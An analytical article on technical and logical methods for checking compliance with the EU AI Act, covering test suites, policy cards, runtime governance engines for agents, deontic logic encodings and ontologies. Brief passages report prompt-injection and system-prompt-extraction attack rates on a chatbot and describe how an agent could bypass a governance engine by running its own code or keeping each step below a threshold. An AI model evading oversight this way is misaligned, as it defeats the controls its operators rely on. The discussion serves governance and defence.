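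Some differences in advice are also justified. A good adviser might well be more cautious about a long loan with a 68-year-old than with a 30-year-old, but the test would count this as bias. It would also pass a chatbot that gave everyone equally hedged, equally readable advice that suited only the wealthy. Paul and Nandy accept that their proxies will miss biases they do not measure.

The probes also don't match the legal requirement. Article 10 concerns the training, validation and testing data, while the probes test the text that the finished system produces. A firm that never examined its data could pass the probes and still fail to meet its duty under Article 10.

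### What the two case studies found

Paul and Nandy tried their criteria on two commercial systems. One is a chatbot that advises customers in a regulated field, drawing on 84,000 documents and answering 12,000 queries a day. They class it as high-risk under the Annex III entry on creditworthiness. The other is a generator that writes 3,500 marketing items a day, which is not high-risk but falls under the transparency duties of Article 50. A team of lawyers and engineers audited both by hand for comparison. The criteria reproduced all eight of the audit's findings on the chatbot and all four on the generator:

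| System | Article | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 9 | Document updates without reassessment, while invented answers rose from 3.2% to 7.1% |
| Chatbot | 9 | Three edits to prompt templates without a compliance review |
| Chatbot | 9 | No entry in the risk register for an ability the model gained in further training |
| Chatbot | 10 | No log of the setting that makes answers vary at random |
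| Chatbot | 10 | Advice that varied with implied demographics on three of the eight measures |
| Chatbot | 11, 53 | No record of who had written the 42,000 examples for further training |
| Chatbot | 14 | Human review of only 50 of 12,000 daily answers |
| Chatbot | 15 | No adversarial testing; 23% of attacks extracted the hidden instructions and 8% elicited prohibited advice |
| Generator | 50 | No machine-readable mark on the output |
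| Generator | 10 | Beauty-product descriptions that varied with demographics on two measures |
| Generator | 11 | No record of what the past marketing copy used for training over-represented |
| Generator | 15 | A safety filter that let through 34% of subtly misleading claims |

For the chatbot, the work took 18 hours, 75% less than the 72 hours for the manual audit. People spent 14 of the 18 hours reviewing the failures the software flagged. The tests added about 45 minutes to each deployment.

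These results are encouraging, but the trial was very small. Even if the findings were a fair sample, a method that missed one in five would still reproduce all 12 about 7% of the time. Paul and Nandy do not say whether they fixed their criteria before seeing the audit's results, which matters because it is easy to write a test for a known problem. In the abstract on the conference website, *Governance-as-Code* presents the 12 findings as failures that two forms of documentation had missed. The paper itself compares the method with human auditors, which is fairer, and credits reviewers with pointing out that the documents were never meant to enforce anything.

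Nor do Paul and Nandy report any false alarms. The manual audit confirmed eight problems, but readers do not learn whether the software flagged eight, or 20 of which people dismissed 12. For a method whose remaining cost is mostly the review of flagged failures, that is the figure a prospective user needs most. The table's companion claim, that the tests covered 43 of 43 criteria, refers to criteria that Paul and Nandy wrote themselves. They leave out quality management, the conformity assessment procedure and registration, and they take a system's risk class as given. (The last of these is no formality. A chatbot that gives financial advice falls under the creditworthiness entry only if someone intends it to evaluate people's creditworthiness.)

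The 18 hours also exclude the time spent writing the criteria and connecting them to the chatbot's data, which Paul and Nandy don't report. The chatbot's owner used to audit it every quarter, which took 72 hours each time, or 288 hours a year. Replacing every audit would save 216 of those hours. The owner has to weigh that saving against the work of building the tests, maintaining them as the law changes, and reviewing failures far more often than once a quarter.

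Three of the four findings on the generator are not breaches of the Act. The European Commission's *Article 8* page shows that Articles 10, 11 and 15 are requirements for high-risk systems, and Paul and Nandy class the generator as limited-risk. Its owner may well want to know that a filter passes a third of misleading claims, but the Act's robustness requirement does not apply to the generator. Only the fourth finding, the missing mark, concerns a duty that does. A release gate with these criteria would have blocked the generator on three grounds that do not apply to it, because tests such as the one for Article 15 ran without first checking whether the article applied. The toy rule on logs included that check in its first lines.

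Paul and Nandy describe three findings as serious enough to trigger penalties: the lack of human oversight, the lack of continuous risk management and the missing mark. None of these duties applied to the systems when they wrote. (They expected the high-risk rules to start in August 2026, before legislators moved the date.)

Paul and Nandy state that both of the chatbot's attack results failed the robustness threshold, but they do not give the threshold's value or any of its inputs, so readers cannot check the verdict. Since the chatbot resisted 92% of the attempts to elicit prohibited advice, the threshold must have been above 0.92, stricter than the 0.89 in the example. It is also unclear where a documented baseline could have come from, since nobody had tested the chatbot against attacks before. Leaving these numbers out goes against their own principle that no number should stay hidden.

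### How many answers a person must review

The finding on human oversight also depends on a hidden number. For systems that act without waiting for approval, Governance-as-Code lets people review a random sample of the output if the sample is large enough to reveal "a 5% quality deviation at 95% confidence". Staff reviewed 50 of the chatbot's 12,000 daily answers, or 0.4%, and Governance-as-Code classed this sample as much too small. Paul and Nandy do not show the formula for the minimum sample size, and the quoted phrase has at least two meanings.

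It could mean that if 5% of the answers are faulty, the reviewers should have a 95% chance of seeing at least one faulty answer. The probability that *n* randomly chosen answers are all sound is then 0.95 to the power of *n*. Or it could mean that the reviewers should be able to estimate the share of faulty answers to within 5 percentage points. The standard formula for that assumes the worst case, in which half the answers are faulty, and includes a small correction because there are only 12,000 answers to draw from.

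```
To see at least one fault:     1 - 0.95^n >= 0.95
                               n = 59

To estimate the fault rate:    n0 = 1.96^2 x 0.5 x 0.5 / 0.05^2 = 384
                               n  = 384 / (1 + 383 / 12,000) = about 372
```

On the first reading, the staff were nine answers short. Their 50 already gave them a 92% chance of seeing a fault, so calling the sample much too small would be wrong. On the second, they needed more than seven times as many, and the criticism is fair. (If the firm already knew that the fault rate was near 5%, about 73 answers would do for the second purpose, but an estimate of 5% give or take 5 points is of little use to anyone.)

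Expressing the requirement as a percentage is misleading in either case. If the chatbot answered 120,000 queries a day, the required samples would be 59 and about 383, hardly more than before, but the percentages would fall to about a tenth of their earlier values.

The sampling rule is reasonable quality control, but it tests only a small part of Article 14. The article does not mention sample sizes, and it also requires that people be able to intervene. A firm could review 372 answers every day and still have no way to stop the chatbot.

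### Rules that follow an agent at work

Most of the 43 criteria are checked before a new version goes live. This works less well for an AI agent than for a CV sorter, which repeats the same kind of task. An agent uses a language model to choose and carry out a series of actions, such as searching a database and then sending an email, and nobody can list all the possible series in advance. Several researchers have therefore proposed rules that software applies to each action as the agent works.

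*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes attaching a file of rules, called a policy card, to every deployed agent. Each card follows a schema, a template with ten required sections that cover, among other things, where the agent may operate, what it may do, which events it must log, when staff must review its performance and which laws apply. Each rule on actions names an actor, an action, an object and a condition, and either allows the action, denies it or refers it to a person. A program called a validator checks the card itself and rejects it if sections are missing or dates are impossible.

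One of Mavračić's examples is a bank's payment agent. It may make a payment of up to 2,000 if the customer has passed the identity check, the fraud score is below 0.70, the payee is not new and there is no match with a sanctions list. It must refer a payment to a person if, for example, the fraud score is 0.70 or higher, or if the payee is new and the amount is at least 1,000. It must refuse a payment if the customer has failed the identity check.

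Such rules are easy for a compliance officer to read, and because they are explicit, their gaps are easy to find. For example, none of the three payment rules that Mavračić prints applies to an unsuspicious payment of 500 to a new payee or 5,000 to a familiar one. The full card may contain further rules for these cases. But the validator's published checks do not test for such gaps, so if one remains, how the payment is handled depends on what the enforcing software does when no rule matches, as with Rego's defaults.

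Mavračić labels the sections of a card with the provisions they relate to, including Annex IV, which lists what technical documentation must contain, and Article 72, on monitoring systems after they go on the market. The validator requires at least one label for the AI Act but does not compare the card's content with the provision cited. The payment agent's card specifies that logs are kept for 90 days. The validator accepts this because it requires only that logs last at least a day and no less than the interval between reviews. A card for a high-risk system could specify the same 90 days and pass, although the Act's minimum is six months.

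Mavračić tested the format by writing cards for banking, medical triage and military planning and running the validator on them. This shows that one template can hold rules from very different fields. Mavračić reports no measurements from a live agent, so it is unknown how often agents governed by a card would break its rules or refer harmless actions to people.

### Judging the whole sequence of actions

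A rule that checks each action separately misses violations that arise only from a combination of actions. An agent's job may include reading a confidential database and emailing clients, but an email sent after reading the database may leak data. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) therefore defines a policy as a function of the agent's identity, everything it has done so far in the task, its proposed next action, and a shared record of what the organisation's other agents have done.

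```
score = policy(agent, actions so far, proposed action, shared record)
```

The score, between 0 and 1, is meant to be the probability that the proposed action breaks the policy. Ordinary access control is a special case that ignores the history, such as a rule that either lets an agent send emails or doesn't. Instructions in a prompt are not policies in this sense, because they make a violation less likely but cannot stop one. The shared record matters when, for example, a bank has to keep its advisers and traders apart, because two agents can each act within their permissions and still pass forbidden information between them.

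Kaptein and colleagues require a policy to give the same score for the same inputs, so an auditor can reproduce every decision from the log. This rules out using a language model as the policy, though the model's output may count as a step in the agent's history.

A policy engine combines the scores from all the policies into one:

```
combined score = 1 - (1 - score 1) x (1 - score 2) x ... x (1 - score n)
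```

One of their eight example policies scores an outgoing message by the most sensitive data the agent has accessed during the task, so data at level 3 of 5 gives 0.6. Another gives a score that rises steadily with the number of steps, so an agent that has used 20 of its permitted 100 steps scores 0.2. The combined score is 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.2), or 0.68. The organisation sets the scores at which the engine lets the action proceed, pauses it for human approval or ends the task.

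Nothing in the derivation of the 0.68 makes it a probability. The 0.6 is a ratio of sensitivity levels, and nobody has shown that 60% of such messages are violations. The 0.2 means that the agent has used a fifth of its steps, which is little evidence of wrongdoing. The formula also treats the policies as independent, and many small scores can combine into a large one. Ten policies that each give 0.05 produce a combined score of 0.40, which might block an action that no single policy would block. Kaptein and colleagues recognise both problems and call calibration the central open problem. Calibration would require many records of agents' work in which experts have marked the real violations, and not enough of these exist yet. Until they do, the yes-or-no policies are better justified than the graded ones.

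The paper maps its framework to Articles 9, 12, 13, 14, 15 and 16. The framework fits Article 12 best, since an engine that monitors every step can log it, along with the engine's decision and the version of the policy in force. For Article 9, the paper presents continuous scoring as risk management over the system's life. But the Act also requires providers to identify risks, and the engine scores only those that someone has already turned into a policy. For transparency and documentation, the framework's policy blocks an agent from running unless its record states a purpose, a risk class and an owner. These three fields cover a small part of the required documentation, and the policy accepts any text in them.

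For Article 15, the example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the agent will read. A policy requires the agent to run a check for personal data before acting on such data. This may limit the damage from one kind of attack, but it does not affect the system's accuracy.

The policy for human oversight under Article 14 blocks an external action by a high-risk agent unless a human approval appears earlier in its history. Any approval counts, so a manager who approved one harmless email at the start of a task would unlock every later one. An organisation could tighten the rule by tying each approval to a particular action. The paper also points out that sending every action to a human reviewer would satisfy the letter of Article 14 but defeat its purpose, because nobody can give real attention to so many requests.

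A later framework, *SARC* (2026), builds on the same idea. It sorts constraints into classes, and its queue for human decisions accounts for how long an action can still be reversed. It adds a mapping to the high-risk uses in Annex III. *SARC* presents the two approaches as complementary, with Kaptein and colleagues' functions performing the evaluation within its structure.

Kaptein and colleagues ran no experiments. As an illustration, they describe an engine from Kyvvu, the company all three work for. They report that it treats scores as signs of severity and may miss some violations when many agents act at once. They hold that there is a guarantee only if an agent's every action has to pass through the engine, not if the agent consults the rules voluntarily. On that view, an agent that merely reads its own Policy Card is well instructed, but nothing guarantees that it will follow the card.

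Even the stricter arrangement assumes that the agent stays inside the environment the engine controls. An agent that can write and run its own code might contact a database directly, bypassing the engine. It might also learn to keep each step below the threshold while working towards a forbidden result. Kaptein and colleagues thought in March 2026 that agents had no reason to do this, but they called the assumption fragile. For high-risk uses, they recommend restricting an agent's ability to run code or confining it to an isolated environment.

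## The case for writing obligations in formal logic

An engine applies the rules it is given, but it doesn't check how they fit together. Mavračić's three payment rules leave some payments uncovered. They also conflict when a customer who has failed the identity check makes a payment with a fraud score of 0.80, because one rule refers the payment to a person and another refuses it. A careful reader can find such faults in three rules, but would struggle to find them in a law with more than a hundred articles.

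Supporters of formal logic want a program to find these faults before anyone runs a test. Once the rules are formulas, a solver can search for a combination of facts that no rule covers, or that two rules treat in opposite ways. It returns an example if one exists and can often prove when none does, which no list of tests can do. *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (2026) applies the method to financial law. It uses a solver to check whether all the encoded provisions are consistent, then adds the facts of a case. A contradiction among the provisions alone points to a fault in the encoding or the law, while one that appears only after the facts are added means that the case breaks the law.

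With formal logic, a program must also reason about whether a duty applies. The marketing generator failed a robustness test under Article 15, although that article covers only high-risk systems. In a logical encoding, the program can derive the robustness duty only from the premise that the system is high-risk.

### Obligation as an operator

Ordinary logic combines true or false statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if". It has no direct way to express a duty. If *c* stands for "the CV sorter complies", then encoding the law as *c* states that the sorter does comply. The encoding becomes false as soon as the sorter doesn't comply, even though breaking a law does not make the law false.

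Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, solves this with an operator, usually written O. The formula O c means that the sorter ought to comply. O c and not-c can both be true, and together they describe a breach. The same operator defines prohibition and permission:

```
O p              p is obligatory
O not-p          p is forbidden
not O not-p      p is permitted
```

The best-known system, standard deontic logic, explains O through possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Some of these worlds are ideal, meaning that everything in them is as the rules require. O p is true if p holds in every ideal world. Two principles follow:

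```
COMBINATION      from O p and O(if p then q), infer O q
NO CONFLICT      O p and O not-p are never both true
```

Combination holds because q must be true in any ideal world where p and "if p then q" are both true. The no-conflict principle follows from the assumption that at least one ideal world exists, since p and not-p cannot both be true in the same world.

### The kinds of expression in the Act

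Lawniczak and Benzmüller (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, read the Act repeatedly to find out what a logic for it would have to express. They found seven kinds of expression and suggested a logic for each:

| Expression | Example | Suggested logic |
|---|---|---|
| Duties, prohibitions, permissions | High-risk systems "shall comply" (Article 8) | Standard deontic logic |
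| Duties triggered by a breach | Corrective action for a system that does not conform (Article 20) | Dyadic deontic logic, in which duties can depend on conditions |
| Duties tied to an agent | Providers must have a quality management system (Article 16) | STIT logic, about who "sees to it that" something happens |
| Beliefs | A provider that considers its system non-compliant (Article 20) | Epistemic logic, about knowledge and belief |
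| Time | Checks that importers make before placing a system on the market (Article 23) | Temporal logic |
| Exceptions | Police use of live facial recognition for certain aims (Article 5) | Non-monotonic logic, in which new facts can cancel a conclusion |
| Vagueness | "Strictly necessary" (Article 5) | Fuzzy logic, with degrees of truth from 0 to 1 |

The suggestion to handle vagueness with fuzzy logic is the least convincing. Fuzzy logic can calculate with the statement that a police search was 0.7 necessary, but someone has to supply the 0.7, and a court still has to decide whether the search was lawful. One of the examples of vagueness, "at a minimum", isn't really vague, since it only marks a list as a lower limit.

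Lawniczak and Benzmüller point out that "shall" usually imposes a duty, but not always. For example, Article 6 uses it to classify certain systems, which "shall be considered" high-risk. Translating every "shall" as the obligation operator O would wrongly turn this classification into a duty to be high-risk.

A single sentence of the Act often combines several of these features. Article 20 requires a provider (an agent) that considers its system non-compliant (a belief about a breach) to take the "necessary" measures (vagueness) immediately (time). Under Article 36, if an outside assessment body stops meeting its requirements, the national authority that approved it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the approval, so one body's breach creates a duty for another. A logic for the whole Act would have to handle these features in combination.

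### A duty that arises from a breach

Articles 16 and 20 provide the best worked example. Article 16 requires providers to ensure that their high-risk systems comply, and Article 20 sets out what they must do when a system does not. Lawniczak and Benzmüller arrange these duties as a puzzle that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. It consists of four statements: the system must comply; if it does not, the provider must take corrective action; if it does, the provider must not take corrective action; and the system does not comply.

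Nothing in these four statements sounds contradictory. Let *a* stand for "the provider takes corrective action". A natural translation into standard deontic logic is:

```
MAIN DUTY              O c
REPAIR DUTY            if not-c, then O a
NO NEEDLESS REPAIR     O(if c, then not-a)
BREACH                 not-c

O a          from the repair duty and the breach
O not-a      from the main duty and the ban on needless repair
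             (by combination)
```

The last two lines break the no-conflict principle. In every ideal world, the system complies and the provider takes no corrective action. But the breach in the real world makes corrective action obligatory, so the provider would also have to take it in every ideal world.

A contradiction does more harm than one wrong answer because, in classical logic, every statement follows from it. Lawniczak (2025) encoded Article 16 this way in *Towards Automated Ethical Reasoning*, the master's thesis behind the paper, and the software proved "falsum", the formula that is always false. A compliance checker built on that encoding could derive any duty.

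Moving the brackets so that the repair duty becomes O(if not-c, then a) removes the contradiction, but the breach then no longer makes corrective action obligatory. The new formula adds nothing to the main duty, which already implies it. The system complies in every ideal world, so not-c is never true there, and O(if not-c, then the provider repaints the office) follows for the same reason.

Dyadic deontic logic gives the operator two places. O(q | p) means that q is obligatory given p. One way to interpret this is to rank the possible worlds from best to worst and make O(q | p) true if q holds in the best of the worlds where p holds. For the CV sorter, the ranking could be:

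```
BEST       complies, no corrective action
           complies, corrective action
           does not comply, corrective action
WORST      does not comply, no corrective action
```

In the best world, the system complies and the provider takes no corrective action, so the main duty and O(not-a | c) both hold. In the better of the two worlds where the system does not comply, the provider takes corrective action, so O(a | not-c) holds. All three obligations can hold alongside the breach because the ban on corrective action and the duty to take it now apply under different conditions.

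Lennart Åqvist's version of the logic uses this ranking. For their experiments, Lawniczak and Benzmüller used a version by José Carmo and Andrew Jones, which assigns duties to each situation directly and separates ideal duties from actual ones. Ideally, the provider sells a compliant system, but once it has sold a non-compliant one, its actual duty is to repair, withdraw, disable or recall it.

The contradiction depends on a premise that the Act does not contain. No sentence in Article 20 forbids a provider to recall a compliant system out of caution. Lawniczak and Benzmüller acknowledge in a footnote that "need not" may be a better reading than "must not". The premise then becomes:

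```
NO NEED TO REPAIR      if c, then not O a
```

Since the system does not comply, this premise has no effect. O not-a no longer follows, and standard deontic logic is consistent again. But O c and O a are both true, so in every ideal world the provider is correcting a system that already complies. Dyadic logic avoids this distortion by requiring corrective action only where the system does not comply. It therefore remains the better choice for Article 20, even though standard deontic logic does not produce a contradiction here.

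The example also simplifies what triggers the duty. Article 20 applies when providers "consider or have reason to consider" that a system does not conform, so a provider with good reason to suspect a problem must act even if the system does conform. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) partly addresses this by letting rules depend on what an agent believes. This would fit a provider that considers its system non-compliant, but it fits less well when the provider merely has reason to, for example because it has received error reports and not read them.

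### Exceptions that have exceptions

Suppose the CV-sorting firm also sells a small tool that converts CVs to a common layout. Annex III lists recruitment, and *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the Act initially treats listed systems as high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts those that pose no significant risk of harm, which may well include the layout tool. But *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) points out that the exemption does not cover systems that profile people. If a new version of the tool also predicts how well each applicant will perform at work, it becomes high-risk again.

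A direct translation into ordinary implications looks like this:

```
ANNEX III        if listed, then high-risk
ARTICLE 6(3)     if listed and no significant risk, then not high-risk
PROFILING        if listed and profiling, then high-risk
```

The original layout tool is listed in Annex III and poses no significant risk, so the program concludes that it is both high-risk and not high-risk. Ordinary implication is monotonic, so adding the fact that the tool poses no significant risk cannot remove the conclusion that it is high-risk.

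An encoder can avoid this by writing the exceptions into the main rule. A listed system is then high-risk if and only if it poses a significant risk or profiles people. This version gives the right answers when all the facts are available. But if the only available fact is that a system is listed, the program reaches no conclusion, whereas the Act treats the system as high-risk until the exemption applies. The encoder also has to rewrite the main rule whenever legislators add an exception.

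Defeasible logic, one of the non-monotonic logics, keeps the three rules separate and ranks them. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, describe how a program reasons with such rules. To prove a conclusion, it needs a rule whose conditions are met. It then examines every rule for the opposite conclusion and must show that the rule's conditions are not met or that a stronger rule defeats it. In the encoding below, the arrow `=>` means "normally leads to", and `>` means "is stronger than":

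```
annex:       listed                          => high-risk
exemption:   listed, no significant risk     => not high-risk
profiling:   listed, profiling               => high-risk

exemption > annex
profiling > exemption
```

| Facts supplied | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Listed | High-risk | No opposing rule applies |
| Listed, no significant risk | Not high-risk | The exemption defeats the Annex III rule |
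| Listed, no significant risk, profiling | High-risk | The profiling rule defeats the exemption |

The rules now follow the structure of the law, and adding an exception takes only one more rule and its rank. But missing facts can still cause a wrong result. If nobody tells the program whether the new version profiles applicants, the profiling rule doesn't apply, and the program wrongly exempts a high-risk system from the requirements. Whoever encodes the law could prevent this by having the exemption apply only when there is documentation that the system does no profiling.

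*A Four-Valued Normative Intermediate Representation for ASP-Oriented Compliance Reasoning* (Yang, Wu and Ji, 2026) deals with missing facts more generally. Its language, MONIR, stores the evidence for and against each fact separately, so a fact can have support on one side, on both or on neither. MONIR is designed to run on answer set programming, in which a solver computes the sets of conclusions that a list of rules allows. It represents exemptions explicitly and lets one rule switch off another. For the layout tool, the exemption would switch off the high-risk duties, and profiling would switch off the exemption. If there were no evidence about profiling, the exemption would still apply, but the program would mark the profiling rule as "pending", and a report could warn the user. If one document recorded profiling and another denied it, the program would cancel the exemption and flag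 the conflict.

Yang and colleagues wrote MONIR for technical standards, so it may suit the harmonised standards better than the Act itself. They prove that a program can evaluate the rules quickly when the evidence is fixed. When facts are missing, checking whether some combination of them would lead to a breach can take far longer, because 30 yes-or-no facts allow about a billion combinations.

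Defeasible logic can rank rights as well as rules. *Normative Risk Assessment in the AI Act* (Ferrigno, Billi and colleagues, 2025) uses it to assess how a new system affects the balance between fundamental rights. The framework ranks the rights, lets particular facts demote a right, and detects collisions between rights and the context in which a deployer uses the system. Readers can inspect the reasoning, but the result depends on the initial ranking, which is a moral and legal judgement.

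### What the experiments in Isabelle showed

Lawniczak and Benzmüller tested their encodings in the proof assistant Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof mechanically. They followed LogiKEy, a framework described in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019). It defines other logics inside Isabelle's own, more expressive logic, so the same tools work for all of them. Sledgehammer searches for proofs, and Nitpick searches for models, which are small sets of possible worlds in which all the given statements are true. Finding a model shows that the statements are consistent. If the rules hold in a model but a proposed conclusion fails, the conclusion does not follow from the rules.

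The simpler encodings worked. They covered three of the prohibitions in Article 5 and two duties triggered by a breach, one for providers and one for importers. Sledgehammer proved the prohibition when a system had all the features of a prohibited practice, and Nitpick found a counterexample when some of the facts were missing. Nitpick confirmed that the two breach examples were consistent, and Sledgehammer proved that the breach triggered the duty in each. Nitpick also found a counterexample to the claim that the provider was obliged to kill everyone, which would have followed from a contradiction.

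These results are modest. Proving the second duty takes a single step, from "if the system does not comply, the provider must act" and "it does not comply" to "the provider must act". The breach examples in Lawniczak's published code express the conditions with an ordinary "if", rather than the two-place operator that makes dyadic logic attractive. Carmo and Jones's logic combines two duties only where it is possible to fulfil both, so it can contain conflicting duties without a contradiction. Finding a model in this logic is therefore weaker evidence that the rules do not conflict than it would be in standard deontic logic.

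Agents were harder to formalize. Lawniczak and Benzmüller tried a STIT logic with time and duties, in which a formula can express that a provider sees to it that a system complies. Sledgehammer proved most of the logic's published axioms and Nitpick refuted none, but Nitpick found no model for the logic as a whole, probably because of how the logic treats time. Every world must have a later one, the "later than" relation is transitive, and no world is later than itself. The worlds therefore form a chain that can neither end nor loop back, which requires infinitely many worlds, but Nitpick searches for finite models. When Lawniczak relaxed the rules so that a world could lie in its own future, Nitpick found a model with one world. The original failure is therefore not evidence of a contradiction in the Act.

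They also extended the Carmo and Jones logic in two ways. One version gives each type of agent, such as providers, its own obligation operator. It handled duties triggered by a breach, and Nitpick found models of it with up to two worlds, but it cannot single out a subset such as small providers. The other version treats the agent as a variable, which allows subsets, but Nitpick found no model of it with more than one world. A one-world model cannot represent a breach, because whatever is obligatory in that world is also true in it.

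These experiments cover very little of the Act. Article 5 now contains ten prohibitions, and the encoding covers fewer than a third of them. In the provider example, a single yes-or-no symbol, `compliance_req`, replaces all the technical requirements for high-risk systems. The program can work out what follows if a CV sorter does not comply, but it cannot determine whether the sorter complies, because it contains nothing about data quality, logging or human oversight. Lawniczak and Benzmüller report no experiments with beliefs or vagueness. They expect the more concrete rules that build on the Act to be a better target for formalisation.

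### An encoding of the 2021 draft

The published code for Article 5 has a fault that none of the tools could detect. The appendix quotes the final text of the Act, but the formulas below it follow the Commission's 2021 proposal:

| Subject | Published code | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Subliminal techniques only | Also purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques |
| Distorted behaviour | Must be the system's purpose | Purpose or effect |
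| Harm | Physical or psychological | Significant harm, with no limit to these two kinds |
| Vulnerability | Age, physical or mental disability | Age, disability, or social or economic situation |
| Social scoring | By public authorities or on their behalf | By anyone |

Suppose a private landlord uses an AI system to score tenants on their social media posts and refuses repairs to those with low scores. The final Act may well prohibit this, but the program cannot derive a prohibition, because the landlord is not a public authority. Conversely, the program could prohibit a system whose psychological harm is too slight to count as significant under the final Act.

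The provider example has a similar fault. Lawniczak and Benzmüller discuss the duty to take corrective action, but their code encodes a duty from the 2021 proposal to inform the authorities of any non-compliance. Under the final Act, the provider must inform the authorities only if the system presents a risk. Isabelle proves what follows from the formulas it receives, so a consistent encoding of a superseded draft passes every check.

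A better file format would make such faults easier to notice. LegalRuleML, a language from the standards body OASIS for exchanging legal rules, stores each rule's source, dates, jurisdiction and responsible authority. It also supports defeasible rules. *Enabling Reasoning with LegalRuleML* (2017) explains that another program must translate the rules into a logic before reasoning with them. The format would have prompted the encoder to record which version of Article 5 the formulas came from, but a person would still have had to compare the formulas with the text. Lawniczak and Benzmüller note that Lean, another proof assistant, could replace Isabelle. Changing the software would not prevent this kind of error either.

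### When language models write the formulas

Writing formulas by hand is slow. Horner and colleagues report that an experienced coder manages four or five pages of law a day, with a serious risk of burnout. At that rate, the Act's 144 pages in the Official Journal would take one person six or seven weeks, which is tedious but feasible for a public authority.

Disagreement between coders is a bigger obstacle than speed. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced coders encoded the same provisions of Australian copyright law. When they worked independently, about 3% of their rules matched in meaning. After they agreed on a common set of terms, between 26% and 53% matched. Two encodings can look different and still give the same verdicts, so these figures may exaggerate the disagreement, but much of it remains to be explained.

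Horner and colleagues had language models write defeasible rules for part of an Australian telecommunications code. The best runs fully reproduced 36 of the 52 rules in an expert's encoding, and the models correctly labelled every duty, prohibition and permission. Much better models have appeared since, but even a perfect model might not score 100%, because the expert's encoding was only one interpretation and models lost marks for adding rules that the legal text supported.

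*Executable Governance for AI* (2025) applies language models to policy texts that include the AI Act, then uses a solver to look for rules that require and forbid the same thing. In one example, from Article 10(5) on using sensitive personal data to detect bias, the models extracted a duty to verify and document that other data would not be enough, and a duty to keep records of why the sensitive data were necessary. The software merged these into one rule. That seems a mistake, because a provider could be right that no other data would do and still fail to record why. The solver cannot detect what was lost in the merge.

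*By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) compares encodings by the decisions they produce. Nine language models formalised ten EU provisions, including Article 5 of the AI Act, as trees of conditions joined by "and" and "or". One of the nine, Claude Opus 4.6, also matched conditions that meant the same thing in different trees. For each pair of trees, a solver then listed the combinations of facts on which the two trees disagreed, and Claude turned selected combinations into short stories for a lawyer to judge. Of the 304 pairs with enough in common to compare, about half disagreed in at least one case, and pairs with more matching conditions did not have noticeably fewer disagreements.

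One story concerned a system, sold to police forces, that infers people's race from their faces. Four models' encodings prohibited it and four did not. They disagreed over an exception in Article 5 that mentions both lawfully acquired biometric datasets and the categorising of biometric data in law enforcement. Four models treated law enforcement as an exception in its own right, while the others also required that the data be lawfully acquired. Legal commentators disagree about the same clause. A test suite built on either reading would have produced a verdict without showing that the clause could be read another way.

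Another disagreement, about unfair contract terms, was an error in which one model had joined two conditions with "and" where the law requires "or". The solver's output has the same form in both cases, so a lawyer has to tell a disputed reading from a mistake. According to Vernie and Grabmair, *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026) found that failures came mostly from choices about how to abstract from the text, and less often from faulty logic.

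The experiment gave the models only the text of each provision, without recitals, guidelines or case law, so some disagreements might disappear with more context. The comparison also misses errors that all the encodings share. In the contract example, two models turned a provision that covers one typical case into a complete definition. Because both encodings contained the same error, the solver did not report it, and Vernie and Grabmair had to find it by reading the trees.

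## The case for shared vocabularies with a human verdict

The three coders who encoded Australian copyright law agreed far more often once they had settled on a common set of terms. Much of their disagreement had been about what to call things.

Supporters of shared vocabularies would standardise the terms for describing an AI system and leave people to decide whether the system is lawful. Their best argument is that much of compliance is passing on facts. The CV-sorting firm needs facts from its suppliers, the bank buying its software needs facts from the firm, and an authority may want to compare the product with ten rivals. If one company writes "candidate ranking", another "talent matching" and a third "applicant scoring", someone has to work out whether the terms mean the same thing, and check again after the next update.

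A common description also remains useful when lawyers disagree about the law. They can dispute whether the police may use software that infers race and still agree on what the software does, who uses it and on whom. When legislators amend the Act, the description remains valid and only the assessment has to change.

*AI Cards* (Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues, 2024) gives good reason to think that a lot of compliance work is of this kind, though it does not measure how much. A provider that builds on other companies' components has to document those too, down to how the training data was labelled. The companies then have to write the technical documentation together, though they may not want to share much information with each other.

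### Things, relations and queries

An ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines the kinds of things in a field and the relations that can hold between them. *Semantic Frameworks to Support the EU AI Act's Risk Management and Documentation* (Golpayegani, 2025) presents two ontologies for the Act. The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) is the general framework, with 56 kinds of things and 61 relations. The Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) adds 402 more specific terms, including 118 purposes and 32 capabilities.

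A description in these terms is a set of short statements, each linking two things by a relation. In plain words, part of a description of the CV sorter might be:

```
CV sorter          has purpose        filtering job applications
CV sorter          has risk           low scores for career breaks
that risk          has consequence    fewer mothers on the shortlist
that consequence   has impact         lost job opportunities
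that impact        affects            right to non-discrimination
```

A query is a pattern that a program looks for in such statements. One of Golpayegani's examples, in the standard query language SPARQL, checks whether a system has a logging measure that addresses a risk to the right to non-discrimination, and returns yes or no. An auditor could also search a thousand descriptions for recruitment systems that have such a risk and no measure against it. That would save a great deal of reading, though the results would show only whether someone recorded a measure, not whether the system actually has one.

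AIRO takes its definitions from the Act where it can and otherwise mostly from international standards, but the two conflict on the most important term, risk. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, whereas the ISO standards define it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which can be positive. Golpayegani therefore wrote a new definition and separated a risk's direct consequence from its impact on people and society. This is sensible, but it means that even the description contains some legal interpretation. If a harmonised standard defined risk differently, as it might, users of AIRO would have to revise their descriptions.

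### From Annex III to five questions

Annex III lists 25 high-risk uses in eight areas. Golpayegani marked the features that make each use high-risk and merged those that overlapped. This left five questions: in which domain the system is used, for what purpose, with what capability, who the deployer is, and who the subject is, meaning the person or group on whom the deployer uses it.

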